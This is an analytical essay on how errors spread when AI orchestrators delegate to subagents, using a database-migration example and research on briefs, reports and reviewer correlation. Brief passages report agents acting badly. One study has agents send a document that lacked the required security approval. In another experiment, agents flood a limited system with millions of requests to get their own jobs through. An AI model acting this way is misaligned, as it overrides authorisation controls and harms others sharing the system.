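In the database migration, each of the 120 files has a small chance of going wrong, and those chances compound. If the instance that writes the conversion table gets one entry wrong and four subagents then apply it, the error propagates. If the four subagents, without seeing each other's work, all misread the same ambiguous sentence in the new library's documentation, their errors are correlated.

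### A hundred subtasks at 99 percent

Suppose a job has 100 subtasks and an instance gets each one right 99 percent of the time. The chance that all of them are right is

0.99^100 = 0.37

Now add a check that catches and repairs 80 percent of errors. Each subtask's chance of ending up wrong falls from 1 percent to 0.2 percent, and the job's chance of success becomes

0.998^100 = 0.82

Neither formula depends on the number of contexts. A single instance with the same reliability would also complete all 100 subtasks only 37 percent of the time, so compounding alone is not a scaffold failure. But dividing the work adds steps. If four briefs and four reports must also be right, each with a 99 percent chance, there are 108 steps, and the chance of getting them all right falls from 37 percent to 34 percent.

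The calculation assumes that errors are independent, that only the check repairs them, and that every subtask is essential. None of these assumptions holds exactly in practice.

Errors often share a cause. Suppose a broken test database ruins all 100 subtasks in 1 percent of runs, and nothing else ever goes wrong. Each subtask is still 99 percent reliable, and the whole job also succeeds 99 percent of the time. If subtasks failed independently at the same rate, there would still be an average of one error per run, but most runs would contain at least one. With the shared cause, on average 99 of every 100 runs have no errors and the other has 100.

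Agents also repair many of their own errors by running tests and trying again, so 37 percent is too low an estimate of the success rate for a job with good tests. But a check can also introduce errors. If the check in the example also spoils 0.5 percent of the subtasks that were right, about 0.7 percent of subtasks end up wrong and the job succeeds only 50 percent of the time, which removes most of the check's benefit.

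Some jobs can tolerate a few failures. If the job above still counts as a success with up to two bad subtasks, it succeeds 92 percent of the time without any check. Anthropic's search for security holes could tolerate far more. In other jobs, a few subtasks matter much more than the rest because all the later work depends on them.

### When later work depends on the error

Suppose one entry in the conversion table is wrong and 12 of the 120 files use the function it covers. The orchestrator can fix the table with one edit if it notices before it starts the subagents. If it notices afterwards, there are 12 wrong files from as many as four contexts. Checking the subagents' work against their briefs would not reveal the problem, because each subagent followed the table correctly.

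*MS-Eval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models fail a task when allowed to delegate that they can do alone. Eight models each attempted 166 workplace tasks, such as managing university courses and reporting on company data, once alone and once as an orchestrator that could start specialised subagents. In 124 of the 1,328 resulting pairs of runs, the lone agent succeeded and the orchestrator failed, while the reverse happened in 130.

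Ding and colleagues attribute over half of those 124 reversals to "delegated failure propagation", in which a failure or an unchecked output passes down the chain of delegation. In one task about teaching assistants' workloads, a data-analysis subagent running GPT-5.6 Sol took only a few steps and returned a summary with information missing. Other subagents used the summary to build a spreadsheet, a Notion page and emails without checking it. The run failed after 41 steps, counting only the slowest subagent whenever several ran in parallel. The same model working alone completed the task correctly in 21 steps.

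The totals hide large differences between models:

| Model | Tasks solved only with subagents available | Tasks solved only alone | Change in success rate, in percentage points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 9 | 45 | −21.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15 | 22 | −4.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 26 | 9 | +10.2 |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 20 | 3 | +10.2 |

The spread of one instance's mistake accounts for 33 of GPT-5.6 Sol's 45 reversals and 14 of Claude Sonnet 5's 22. But with Qwen 3.8 Max in the same arrangement, 7 of the 20 gains came from subagents that checked the work and fixed bugs. GPT-5.6 Sol may have done badly partly because it delegated so much. It started subagents on 93.5 percent of the tasks the researchers judged one agent could handle efficiently, compared with 59.7 percent for Qwen 3.8 Max and 16.8 percent for Kimi K3.

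Subagents did not cause all 124 reversals, because 27 of them, across three of the models, happened in runs where the orchestrator never started a subagent. Chance could explain these 27, and so could the longer instructions that orchestrators received. But GPT-5.6 Sol's split of 45 to 9 is much too lopsided to be chance, which makes it the strongest evidence here that propagation can outweigh the benefits of delegation.

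### What the amplification factors measure

Kim and colleagues' comparison of single agents and teams reports an "error amplification" factor that looks like a direct measure of propagation. A single agent has a factor of 1 by definition. The factor is 17.2 for independent agents, which never compare answers. It is 7.8 for agents that debate, 5.1 for the hybrid arrangement and 4.4 for subagents under an orchestrator.

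It would be easy to conclude that independent teams fail 17 times as often as a single agent, but the paper defines two different factors. The *task-level* factor is a ratio of failure rates:

task-level factor = (share of tasks the team fails) / (share of tasks the single agent fails)

The *trace-level* factor measures the extra computation caused by coordination failures between agents, which Kim and colleagues estimated from the tokens in the transcripts. Both 17.2 and 4.4 are trace-level factors.

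The 17.2 figure could not be a ratio of failure rates in this study. The single agents failed 53.4 percent of their tasks on average, so even a team that failed every task would have a failure rate only 1.87 times as high. Independent agents failed 63.0 percent on average and an orchestrator with subagents failed 53.7 percent, which gives ratios of 1.18 and 1.01. Kim and colleagues put the task-level factor at roughly 1.1 to 1.3.

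The 17.2 figure is hard to interpret even as a measure of extra work. The independent teams took only 58 percent more turns than a single agent, so their total work grew far less than seventeenfold. They also exchanged no messages, and the paper's breakdown of errors lists no coordination failures for them.

The factor doesn't help predict success either. Its regression coefficient is indistinguishable from zero (p = 0.658). That test is weak because each arrangement has a single value of the factor for all six benchmarks, so its effect is hard to separate from the effects of other differences between arrangements.

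In the study's three arrangements where an orchestrator or other agents review the answers, factual errors were on average 22.7 percent less frequent than with a single agent, while teams of independent agents had 4.6 percent more. This suggests that comparing results catches mistakes. But teams with an orchestrator succeeded on 46.3 percent of tasks and single agents on 46.6 percent, so under a fixed budget the effort spent on coordination apparently cancelled out the benefit.

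### Why some chains reduce errors

Errors don't always grow as work passes from one instance to the next. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains of agents. Each agent read the original question and all earlier answers, then wrote an updated answer. The agents used GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 70B, and the questions covered ten fields.

To measure hallucination, meaning plausible statements without factual support, Jamshidi and colleagues split each answer into individual claims. They scored each claim by comparing it with reference facts and by asking a language model to judge it, then gave each answer a hallucination score from 0 to 1. In chains of three agents, the average score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last. They also call their measure an amplification factor, but they define it as the last score divided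 by the first. Here it is 0.644, and any value below 1 means that hallucination decreased.

Factual accuracy fell slightly at the same time, from 0.789 to 0.769. Jamshidi and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between suppressing hallucinations and preserving facts. For instance, an agent that deletes doubtful claims will also remove some true ones.

The design gave later agents a good chance of noticing errors. Each agent saw the original question, whereas a subagent in the migration sees only its brief and whatever files it opens. Each agent's only job was to revise the answer. In the failed task about teaching assistants, the later subagents had spreadsheets and emails to produce, and no one was assigned to check the summary. The experiment also compares the first and last agents in a chain, so the improvement may come from revision alone, and a single instance that revised its own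 answer twice might have improved too.

### Failed repair and first errors

*Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026) studied debates, in which several agents answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own. The study ran 7,300 tasks in areas such as medicine, finance, ethics and programming. In 3,211 cases the debate went beyond one round and still ended with a wrong answer. Automatic labelling found that agents failed to recover from or correct an error in 94.9 percent of these cases.

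That percentage means little by itself, because a debate that contains an error and ends with the wrong answer has almost by definition failed to recover. A more useful comparison is with 500 successful debates, 91.2 percent of which also contained at least one error.

| Type of error | Successful debates | Failed debates |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reasoning | 35% | 35% |
| Use of tools or evidence | 39% | 38% |
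| Agreeing too early | 20% | 71% |
| Sticking to a wrong framing of the question | 8% | 60% |

Reasoning errors were equally common in failed and successful debates. The two differed in whether the agents settled on an answer too early or kept a mistaken view of the question. Many failures began in the second round, when agents first saw each other's answers.

Debate usually failed to correct a wrong majority. Across six datasets, most agents started with the wrong answer in about 61 percent of debates, and the group corrected itself in about a third of those. When most agents started with the right answer, the group abandoned it about one time in eleven. Groups corrected 61 percent of wrong majorities on medical questions, but 11 percent on ethical ones.

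Pitre and colleagues note that their study doesn't cover software development or long tasks in which agents interact mainly through files and tools. They used open-weight models, some with as few as 3 billion parameters, that are far weaker than the models behind current coding agents. Subagents in a migration also don't normally vote on the answer, and a failing test is harder to dismiss than another agent's opinion. The study's percentages probably don't apply to coding agents, but it's plausible that an orchestrator will also make some mistakes in nearly every long run and that the outcome will depend on which ones it repairs.

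### Why several copies make weak reviewers

An obvious way to improve repair is to add reviewers. Suppose three reviewers each miss 20 percent of errors, and a single objection is enough to trigger a repair. If their misses are independent, all three overlook the same error with probability

0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008

or 0.8 percent. If the reviewers always miss the same errors, all three overlook 20 percent, and two of them are wasted.

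Real reviewers will probably fall somewhere in between. Suppose 10 percent of errors are invisible to every instance of the model, and each reviewer independently misses one in nine of the others. Each reviewer still misses 20 percent of all errors. The table shows the three cases for the job with 100 subtasks, each 99 percent reliable before review.

| Relation between reviewers | Errors that all three miss | Chance that the whole job succeeds |
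| --- | --- | --- |
| Independent | 0.8% | 99% |
| Some shared blind spots | 10.1% | 90% |
| Identical | 20% | 82% |

In the middle case even forty reviewers would still miss 10 percent of errors. A majority vote does worse than a rule that acts on any objection. With independent reviewers, at least two of the three miss the same error 10.4 percent of the time. (Acting on any objection also produces more false alarms, which matters if repairs can spoil good work.)

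Instances of the same model can make very similar choices, as Anthropic's experiments with groups of agents show. In an early version of its game-building experiment, all the agents started at the same time, and 18 of 30 gave their Git branch the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another experiment, each agent in a group had to build something impressive on its own. More than half chose either a ray tracer, which renders images by simulating light, or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, even though they could communicate.

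When many agents make the same choice, they can also cause harm that one agent alone would not. Anthropic asked agents to manage job queues on a system with limited bandwidth. With no other way to coordinate, the agents set up programs that polled the system 30 times a second to get their own jobs through. In one run, the agents sent 2.4 million job requests and the system accepted 117.

Anthropic expects more variety in ordinary use, where agents have different contexts and may run on different models. Agents that choose the same branch name may not miss the same bugs, so these experiments don't show where real reviewers would fall in the table. But subagents with nearly identical briefs, such as the four in the migration, work in conditions close to those in which Anthropic saw the most conformity.

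Pitre and colleagues found that, among failed debates, teams made up of a single model had more recovery failures than mixed teams but fewer communication failures. They suggest that copies of one model coordinate easily but miss the same errors.

Mixing models is not a reliable fix, however. Kim and colleagues tried 13 mixed teams on a web-research benchmark and compared each with a team that used only its stronger model. Mixed teams that debated scored 2 points higher on average, while those with an orchestrator scored 12.6 points lower. Most of these teams paired a strong model with a much weaker one, so the experiment can't separate the benefit of variety from the harm of using a weaker model.

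Giving reviewers better evidence seems to help more than adding reviewers. On two sets of questions that require combining several facts, Pitre and colleagues found that letting agents retrieve documents cut the failure rate from 74.6 to 36.4 percent. Increasing the team from three agents to seven made no significant difference. In the migration, the equivalent evidence would come from a test that runs each converted file and compares the dates it writes with the old ones. The model's misunderstanding of the library wouldn't affect this test unless the same model also wrote the expected dates.

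### A bug in the orchestrator's script

When an orchestrator launches subagents from a script, one bug can affect all of them. Here is a short Python script that divides the migration into four groups:

```
files = sorted(all_python_files)         # 120 files
for i in range(4):
    group = files[i*30 : i*30 + 29]      # bug: should be i*30 + 30
    start(BRIEF.format(files=group))     # the same brief for every group
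```

Python leaves out the end position of a range, so each group has 29 files instead of 30, and no subagent converts the 30th, 60th, 90th or 120th file. All four subagents convert every file in their briefs and correctly report that they have finished. The mistake is one wrong number in a tool call in the orchestrator's transcript, so even a careful review of all four subagents' work would not reveal it.

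The shared brief carries a similar risk. Suppose an orchestrator forgets the date format in 5 percent of the briefs it writes. If it writes four briefs separately and the omissions are independent, at least one brief lacks the format in about 19 percent of runs. If it uses one template for all four, the format is missing in only 5 percent of runs, but then every subagent lacks it. The average number of faulty briefs per run is the same in both cases.

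The template therefore makes bad runs rarer but worse. It also makes faults harder to notice, because comparing four groups of files may reveal that one has a different date format, but it won't reveal a fault that all four share. Running the subagents on four different models would not help much, because all of them would start from the same incomplete instructions. With a template, though, one edit corrects every later brief.

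Scripts can also hide a shared failure when they combine results. Anthropic's sample workflow, for example, discards empty results, so if a malformed brief made 30 of 100 subagents stop with an error, the workflow would just produce a shorter list. Comparing the number of results with the number of subagents launched would reveal that some are missing.

Different checks catch the two bugs in the migration. Searching the whole folder for uses of the old library would find the four unconverted files, because the search doesn't rely on the script's list. The orchestrator could catch the missing date format by running one subagent first and comparing the dates its files write with the old output before launching the other three. If each subagent takes twelve minutes, this adds about twelve minutes to the job, and a faulty brief spoils 29 files instead of 116.

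## What is lost between the brief and the report

A subagent starts with much less information than the orchestrator has about the whole job, but by the end it has much more about its own part. The brief is supposed to give the subagent the context it lacks, and the report is supposed to pass what it learned back to the orchestrator. If the brief is bad, the subagent may do careful work on the wrong task. Even when the work is sound, the orchestrator can't tell which parts to rely on if the report is bad.

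In the database migration, suppose the orchestrator sends this brief to the second subagent:

```
Convert files 31-60 from the old database library to the new one.
Use the attached conversion table. All tests for these files must pass.
Return a list of changes.
```

The brief omits the user's rule about dates. The new library puts the month first by default, no test covers the order, and the subagent accurately reports "30 files converted, tests pass." The subagent doesn't mention dates because nothing in its context indicates that they matter. The orchestrator has the rule in its context, but it can't tell from the report that the new files break it.

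### What briefs leave out

An orchestrator can easily fail to pass on a detail that is in its own context. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) had models build AI agents for simulated businesses. In its scaffold, an orchestrator interviews the customer, and a coding subagent writes the program, seeing only the orchestrator's written instructions. In about 10 percent of builds, the orchestrator left out the exact names of the program's input and output fields. This small omission can ruin a build, because a program that expects a field called `message` may reject every request that contains `messages`.

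The strongest models did not have this problem. Claude Opus 5 scored 55.7 percent in the divided scaffold and 51.7 percent in Claude Code, with about the same number of tokens. A capable orchestrator can apparently write a complete brief, at least when the job has only one coding subagent.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the All-in-One Agent*, studied handovers in a simulated company with 11 agents in six departments. No agent can use another department's specialised tools, so every task requires delegation. Yu and colleagues found three recurring kinds of failure:

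- The agent never contacts the colleague whose tools the job needs.
- The request lacks something essential. For example, an agent asks the knowledge-base specialist to update an article but doesn't include the new text.
- The request comes too early. One agent asked the testing specialist to edit a file on a Git branch that did not exist yet, then created the branch and never repeated the request.

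On operational tasks with several stages, DeepSeek-V4-Pro completed 78 percent of the stages but only 50 percent of the tasks. Yu and colleagues attribute the gap to errors that accumulate along the chain of delegation. But these tasks typically have three stages, and 0.78 × 0.78 × 0.78 is 0.47, so independent failures at each stage would produce about the same gap even if no information were lost. The individual cases are better evidence than the scores. Yu and colleagues don't count how often each kind of failure occurs, and no agent in the benchmark has every permission, so we can't tell from the results how many failures come from dividing the work.

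A subagent could ask about anything missing from its brief, but agents seldom do. In *AM-Bench* (2026), agents were worse at following constraints that the task description left unclear, and they rarely asked for clarification. The migration brief looks complete, so the subagent has even less reason to ask.

Users can also be wrong about what a brief contains. Garg had loaded skills with coding and design guidance into a Claude Code session and assumed that new subagents would follow them. The subagents didn't, because they don't inherit the main session's active skills unless the orchestrator passes them on. Garg solved this by having the orchestrator name the relevant skill file in each brief.

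### When a requirement becomes a remark

A constraint can also stay in the text but no longer be presented as binding. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a company document that nobody may send to a vendor without security approval. A reviewing agent notes that the approval is missing. The handover describes the approval as a formality to complete afterwards, and the next agent acknowledges that the approval is missing but sends the document anyway.

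Sun and colleagues ran 1,296 episodes of this kind with six model configurations. In every episode, the reviewer had correctly identified the obstacle. A model then wrote the handover, and a separate model call chose an action without access to the full policy.

| Kind of handover | Obstacle omitted or weakened | Forbidden action chosen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewer's finding passed on unchanged | 0% | 0% |
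| Finding summarised several times | 97% | 32% |
| Approval left for the next agent to sort out | 77% | 61% |
| Finding fitted into an existing plan | 65% | 29% |

These percentages don't measure how often agents write bad handovers, because the experiment called for each kind by design. The acting model was also told to treat the handover as authoritative and not to let caveats alone stop it, which made a weakened requirement more dangerous than it might otherwise be.

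The repairs are more useful for anyone writing a brief. In one comparison, the acting model chose the forbidden action 81 percent of the time. Restoring only the unmet condition ("approval is missing") reduced this to 73 percent, while restoring only the label that marked it as a reason to stop reduced it to zero. In the migration, a subagent could read "dates are currently day/month/year" and ignore it, whereas "Do not change the date format; if a file can't keep it, stop and report" states both the constraint and what to do if it can't be met.

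Telling the acting model to check for authorisation before it acts also works. When Sun and colleagues did this with a set of damaged handovers, without repairing them, forbidden actions fell from 85 to 2 percent. The handovers were still wrong, so any later agent that used them without such a check would face the same risk.

### Looking up facts directly and through subagents

Briefs can also contain false additions. Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Delegation*, found many of these in an experiment that compared delegation with direct work on some very simple tasks. Each question asked for several unrelated facts:

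- the publication years of five books
- the ages of the people who won a particular Nobel Prize
- the economic growth rates of four countries
- the launch years of four products

One set of questions covered facts from before the models' training cutoff, the date when their training data ends. The other covered facts from 2025 and 2026, after the cutoff, so the models had to look them up.

The four models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3-30B. Each worked in four ways: from memory, as a single agent with web search, as an orchestrator that had to delegate every lookup, and as an orchestrator that could choose between delegating and answering from memory. Neither orchestrator could search the web itself, and both received only the subagents' final answers, not their transcripts.

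| Arrangement | Earlier facts | Later facts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No web search | 0.53 | 0.01 |
| Single agent with search | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Optional delegation | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Forced delegation | 0.77 | 0.66 |

On average, forced delegation did as well as the single agent on the earlier facts. It got 34 of every 100 later facts wrong, compared with 25 for the single agent, so at least 9 of the 34 were scaffold failures. This is one of the cleaner comparisons available because both arrangements used the same model and search tools.

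Budgets probably don't explain the gap, although they weren't identical. For five books, the single agent could make 10 searches, while an orchestrator could start 10 subagents with two searches each, for a total of 20. But the single agent could use six searches on one difficult book, whereas a subagent had to stop after two and any replacement had to start over.

The models also differ widely around this average. GPT-5's score fell from 0.89 alone to 0.35 with forced delegation on the later growth rates, and from 0.91 to 0.60 on the later books. Those two results account for more than half of the overall gap. Qwen3-30B, the weakest of the four when working alone, did better with forced delegation in six of eight comparisons, by up to 25 percentage points.

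Stojanovska and colleagues identify three causes. The first is false information in the briefs. The questions about books listed titles without saying they were books, and when GPT-5 delegated, it usually added what kind of work each title was. Under forced delegation, these additions were right 93 percent of the time for earlier books and 6 percent for later ones. Asked about *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel, GPT-5 told its subagent to find the release year of the Lord Huron song of that name. The subagent answered 2015, which is correct for the song.

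A single agent also makes wrong guesses. When GPT-5 searched directly and added the kind of work to its first query, it named the right kind for only 63 percent of later books. But a single agent has the guess, the original question and the search results in one context and can compare them, whereas a subagent receives the guess as part of its instructions. In its brief for *The Calamity Club*, another 2026 novel, the orchestrator asked for a film. The right book appeared three times in the subagent's search results, but the subagent still guessed 1913, and the orchestrator accepted that answer.

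The second cause is poor communication of what happened during the search. Websites often refused access, and the orchestrator learned of this only if the subagent mentioned it. In one case, an orchestrator kept sending subagents to a World Bank page that they couldn't open. When a page refused access, single agents still got 73 percent of the affected facts right, compared with 54 percent under forced delegation. (The two groups did not fail on exactly the same facts, so part of that difference may reflect harder questions.)

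Orchestrators also couldn't see the evidence behind an answer. One rejected 2016, the correct date for a novel, because the model remembered the date as 2022. Such rejections were rare, at 0.3 percent or less. More often, about 9 percent of the time for later facts, the orchestrator delegated a question again after receiving a correct answer.

The third cause is inefficient use of tools. Some orchestrators gave one subagent several items to look up, and subagents sometimes repeated a search in slightly different words. Of consecutive searches about the same item, 11 percent were effectively repeats under delegation, compared with 7 percent with a single agent. GPT-5 accounts for most of that difference, which seems too small to explain much of the lost accuracy.

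Simple instructions did little to help. Telling agents not to repeat searches had almost no effect. Telling subagents to report pages they couldn't open raised GPT-5's score on growth rates from 0.35 to 0.44 under forced delegation, still about half of what it scored alone. The same instruction lowered gpt-oss-120b's score from 0.73 to 0.64. Forbidding orchestrators to add details would also block additions that help. Adding the novelist's name to the title *Sebring*, for instance, led a subagent to the right book.

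All four models date from 2025, and AppSci-Bench suggests that the best current ones write better briefs. The later questions were also few, with only 20 about books and 12 about Nobel Prizes. But newer models may still make false additions for the same reason. An orchestrator fills in details from memory, which is least reliable on recent or private matters, such as a company's own database library. Such matters are often the reason for starting a search.

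### What reports leave out

A report is a selection, made by an instance that doesn't know what the orchestrator needs. Compare two reports that the second subagent might send after converting its 30 files:

```
Short:   30 files converted, tests pass, two helper functions renamed.

Longer:  30 files converted, tests pass, two helper functions renamed
         (9 files outside this group also use them).
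         billing.py: no test covers date output; library default used.
         orders.py: two approaches failed before this one. Cause unknown.
```

Both reports are accurate, but the longer one lets the orchestrator warn the other subagents about the renamed functions. The orchestrator can also catch the mistake in the brief by comparing the date format in the report with the one the user wanted.

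Evidence seems to be the most valuable part of a report. In *Proactive Agentic Orchestration* (2026), a subagent's message during a task has three parts: the state of its work, a request for a change of direction, and the tool results that support the request. Removing any one of them reduced the success rate on the GAIA2 benchmark, and removing the tool results reduced it most. Each result is the average of only two runs, so the order could change with more data. Evidence probably matters because without it an orchestrator has to accept a claim on trust or repeat the work, which is the same problem Stojanovska and colleagues' orchestrators had.

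A subagent can also leave out a fact because it seems unimportant given what the subagent knows. Anthropic tested this with "hidden profile" tasks, in which a group has enough information to make the right choice but no single member does. Suppose four agents are choosing between two job candidates. All four know the same four points in favour of the first candidate, and each also knows two points in favour of the second that no other agent knows. Each agent knows more points in favour of the first candidate, but together they know eight in favour of the second and only four in favour of the first.

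In Anthropic's experiment, groups of four agents discussed choices like this about hiring, investment or property, and then voted. Each model did 400 episodes. Groups running Claude Mythos 5 chose the right option about 85 percent of the time. Groups running the other models did so 17 to 36 percent of the time, worse than tossing a coin, because the shared facts pointed to the wrong option. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time, so dividing the information among four contexts caused nearly all the failures.

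Anthropic compares the result with research on human groups, where people either never mention what only they know or stop pressing it once a consensus forms. Subagents that report to an orchestrator should face less pressure from a majority, but they can still fail to mention the decisive fact. In the migration, one subagent might find that the accounting program rejects dates with the month first and leave this out of its report because all its tests passed. The tasks were designed to make private facts decisive, so the percentages are weak evidence about ordinary work, where the facts that everyone has usually support the right conclusion.

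### A formula for how much gets through

He (2026), in *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield*, proposes a formula for how many of the facts that agents discover are still present when the top agent writes its final answer:

Y = C^k × μ^(k−1) × N^(1−δ)

- N is the number of findings, such as facts retrieved or test results.
- Y is the expected number that survive.
- k is the number of tiers. A single agent working alone has one tier, and an orchestrator with subagents has two.
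- C is the chance that a finding survives one summary when it has no competition. He estimates 0.571.
- δ measures how quickly that chance falls as findings compete for attention. An agent with b items in front of it keeps each one with probability C × b^(−δ). He estimates δ = 0.34.
- μ is the chance that a subagent does what its brief intended. He estimates 0.939, so about one brief in sixteen goes wrong.

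Suppose there are 100 findings. A lone agent keeps each with probability 0.571 × 100^(−0.34) = 0.119, so about 11.9 survive. Now suppose ten subagents collect ten findings each. A subagent keeps each of its findings with probability 0.571 × 10^(−0.34) = 0.261, and the orchestrator, with ten reports in front of it, does the same. Allowing for misunderstood briefs, the probability of surviving both stages is

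0.261 × 0.261 × 0.939 = 0.064

and about 6.4 findings survive.

Smaller contexts don't help here, because competing with ten items twice carries the same penalty as competing with 100 items once. The extra tier only adds another summary and another brief, which together keep 0.571 × 0.939, or 54 percent, of what a lone agent would keep.

The formula is a good way to think about the problem, but its numbers should be treated with caution because the paper has only one author and the constants come from different datasets. C and δ come from 600 transcripts of a research agent, while μ comes from the labelled failures in MAST, mostly from the variation within one of the MAST systems.

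C is the weakest of the three because it was measured on web searches rather than subagents' reports. In the 550 cases where a search returned exactly one result, the agent mentioned that result in its next turn 57.1 percent of the time. An agent may ignore a search result because it is useless, whereas a subagent writes its report for the orchestrator to read. If C for real reports were 0.9, the second tier would keep about 85 percent of what a lone agent keeps, instead of 54 percent.

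The data in He's paper also don't fit a single curve. When a search returned between 5 and 41 results, the agent mentioned about a third of them regardless of the number, while the formula predicts a fall from 33 to 16 percent. The steeper decline appeared only in He's measurements of whether the agent ever used a result later, as its context filled. Other simplifications favour delegation, such as counting the orchestrator's ten reports as ten items no matter how many findings each contains.

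The paper also makes a case for delegation. An orchestrator's context lasts for the whole job, so any error that enters it can affect everything afterwards, while an error in a subagent's context may disappear with the subagent. If each item has a 1 percent chance of being wrong, a lone agent that reads 100 findings has a 37 percent chance of an error-free context, and an orchestrator that reads ten reports has a 90 percent chance. Multiplying each probability by the number of surviving findings, as He does, gives 4.4 for the lone agent and 5.8 for the orchestrator, which favors delegation.

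This calculation holds only if a report is no more likely to contain an error than a single finding is, which is doubtful when the report summarises ten findings. He also acknowledges that it is too harsh to count the whole job as failed because of any error. The benefit is probably real but smaller than calculated.

Delegation can also be cheaper, since long contexts are expensive to reread. According to a calculation by He, two tiers deliver more than a single tier for the same spending once a job has more than about 400 findings. The median Claude Code session in the data had 22 tool results.

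### Can a summary be better than its source?

Behind these measurements is a general argument that delegation can only lose information. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, base it on a theorem called the data processing inequality. Let A be the right answer, S the full source and M a message written from the source alone. Then

I(A; S) ≥ I(A; M)

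where I(A; S), the mutual information, measures how much knowing S reduces uncertainty about A.

The best possible use of a source is at least as good as the best possible use of its summary, because anyone who has the source can write the same summary and then do whatever a reader of the summary would have done. Someone who has only the summary can't always do what a reader of the source could. For example, a reader of "30 files converted, tests pass" can't work out which files had no test for dates.

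Tran and Kiela tested the prediction on questions that require combining several facts, giving single agents and teams the same number of reasoning tokens. With 500 tokens, the single agent averaged 39.0 percent, a chain of agents 37.6 and a debate 38.0. The single agent was the best or statistically tied with the best at every budget except 100 tokens, where Tran and Kiela say that neither arrangement did any useful reasoning. The questions were short and came with no long documents to divide between agents, so teams had little chance to benefit from separate contexts. The strongest model tested was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which is now well behind the best models.

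The theorem is beyond dispute, but *PACE* (2026) identifies two conditions for it: the total reasoning budget stays the same, and the single agent reasons as well in a long context as in a short one. It also matters what the summary replaces. If a subagent reads 30 files that the orchestrator would never have opened, its report adds information to the orchestrator's context. The theorem implies only that an ideal reader would do at least as well with the files as with the report.

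*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020) explains that how much information a reader can use depends on how much computation it can do. Unlimited computation could recover the meaning of an encrypted message, but a reader with limited computation gets nothing from it until someone decrypts it. Decryption adds no information in the classical sense, but it makes the information usable. Models also have limited computation, so a model might do better with a 300-token report than with the 90,000 tokens it summarizes.

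Whether this happens depends on how badly models handle long contexts, and the evidence is mixed. *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?* (2026) tested 26 models on questions about documents, using contexts of 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. With the longer context, the median model's accuracy was 10.4 percentage points lower, and most models invented more answers about things that weren't in the documents. One model showed no decline.

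Newer models can do much better. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) reports a test that padded a set of puzzles with thousands of irrelevant ones. As the context grew from about 99,000 to 790,000 tokens, GPT-5.5's accuracy fell from 44.2 to 42.0 percent, a difference small enough to be chance. The whole migration, at 360,000 tokens of code, is well within that range.

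Contradictory text may do more harm than irrelevant padding, however. *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not* (2026) reports that neutral filler did almost no harm to four of the five small models tested, while adding a single statement that contradicted the right one multiplied the losses by between 9 and 110. If larger models share this weakness to any degree, it is bad to read a subagent's full transcript, because it contains many contradictions, such as when a test fails and later passes, or when the agent tries one function and then replaces it. A report that includes only the final state leaves these contradictions out, though it should still mention a failed approach that another subagent might try.

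Among 7,244 Claude Code and Codex sessions, He found that only 7.8 percent ever started a subagent, usually early on. Doubling the material already in the context slightly reduced the odds of starting one, which suggests that long contexts are not the main reason agents delegate.

An orchestrator can also pass on more information by attaching files to a brief, without writing a longer message. The orchestrator does this in the system behind *Multi-agent Autoformalization of Tensor Network Theory* (2026), which translates mathematics into a form that a computer can check. The files may include a style guide, a list of statements already known to be false, or a memo from an earlier agent that searched for useful results. In the migration, a file with the user's original request could accompany all four briefs, so that no subagent would depend on the orchestrator's paraphrase.

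A subagent can also save its test results and failed attempts in a file and name that file in its report. The orchestrator needs a reason to open the file, and the report can give one in about ten tokens with a line such as "billing.py: no test covers date output".

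## Subagents that change the same files at the same time

Instances can share much more information through attached and shared files than through a brief or a report, but one instance may change a file while another still relies on the earlier version. In the database migration, for example, all four subagents use the same helper functions and test database. *Position* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that what looks like poor communication between agents is often a failure to control simultaneous access to shared state, a problem that database designers have studied for decades.

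Several different things can go wrong:

- A *stale read* occurs when an instance acts on something it read earlier, unaware that another instance has since changed it.
- A *lost update* occurs when two instances read the same version of a file and both edit it, and the second to save overwrites the first one's edit.
- *Conflicting design decisions* are choices that work separately but not together, such as one subagent passing dates around as text and another as date objects.
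- *Duplicated work* occurs when two instances do the same job, such as writing two versions of one helper function.
- A *deadlock* occurs when instances wait for each other in a circle, so that none of them can continue.
- A *late result* is a report or a change that arrives after the orchestrator has moved on or given up.

Stale reads and lost updates depend on timing, and would not happen if the agents worked one after the other. Agents can make conflicting design decisions even if no file changes after they read it. *The Specification Gap* (2026) gives an example in which two agents wrote parts of the same Python class. One stored students, courses and scores as lists, and the other stored them as dictionaries. A third agent merged the two parts. Given the full specification, the third agent produced a version that passed 30 of 31 tests. Given only an automatic report of the conflicts,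 it produced one that passed 2. The report identified the disagreement but not which choice the rest of the program needed.

### A stale read, minute by minute

Suppose each subagent in the migration now works in its own worktree instead of the shared folder. Subagent A is responsible for `dates.py`, which defines the function `format_date`. Subagent B is responsible for `billing.py`, which uses that function.

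| Minute | Instance | Event |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | B | Reads `dates.py`, where `format_date` takes one argument, the date |
| 4 | A | Adds a second required argument, the order of day and month, and updates the calls in its own files |
| 6 | B | Writes calls in `billing.py` that pass only the date |
| 8 | A | Runs its tests, which pass |
| 9 | B | Runs its tests, which pass because B's copy still has the old `dates.py` |
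| 12 | Orchestrator | Merges both copies without a conflict |
| 13 | Orchestrator | Runs `billing.py`, which stops with an error about a missing argument |

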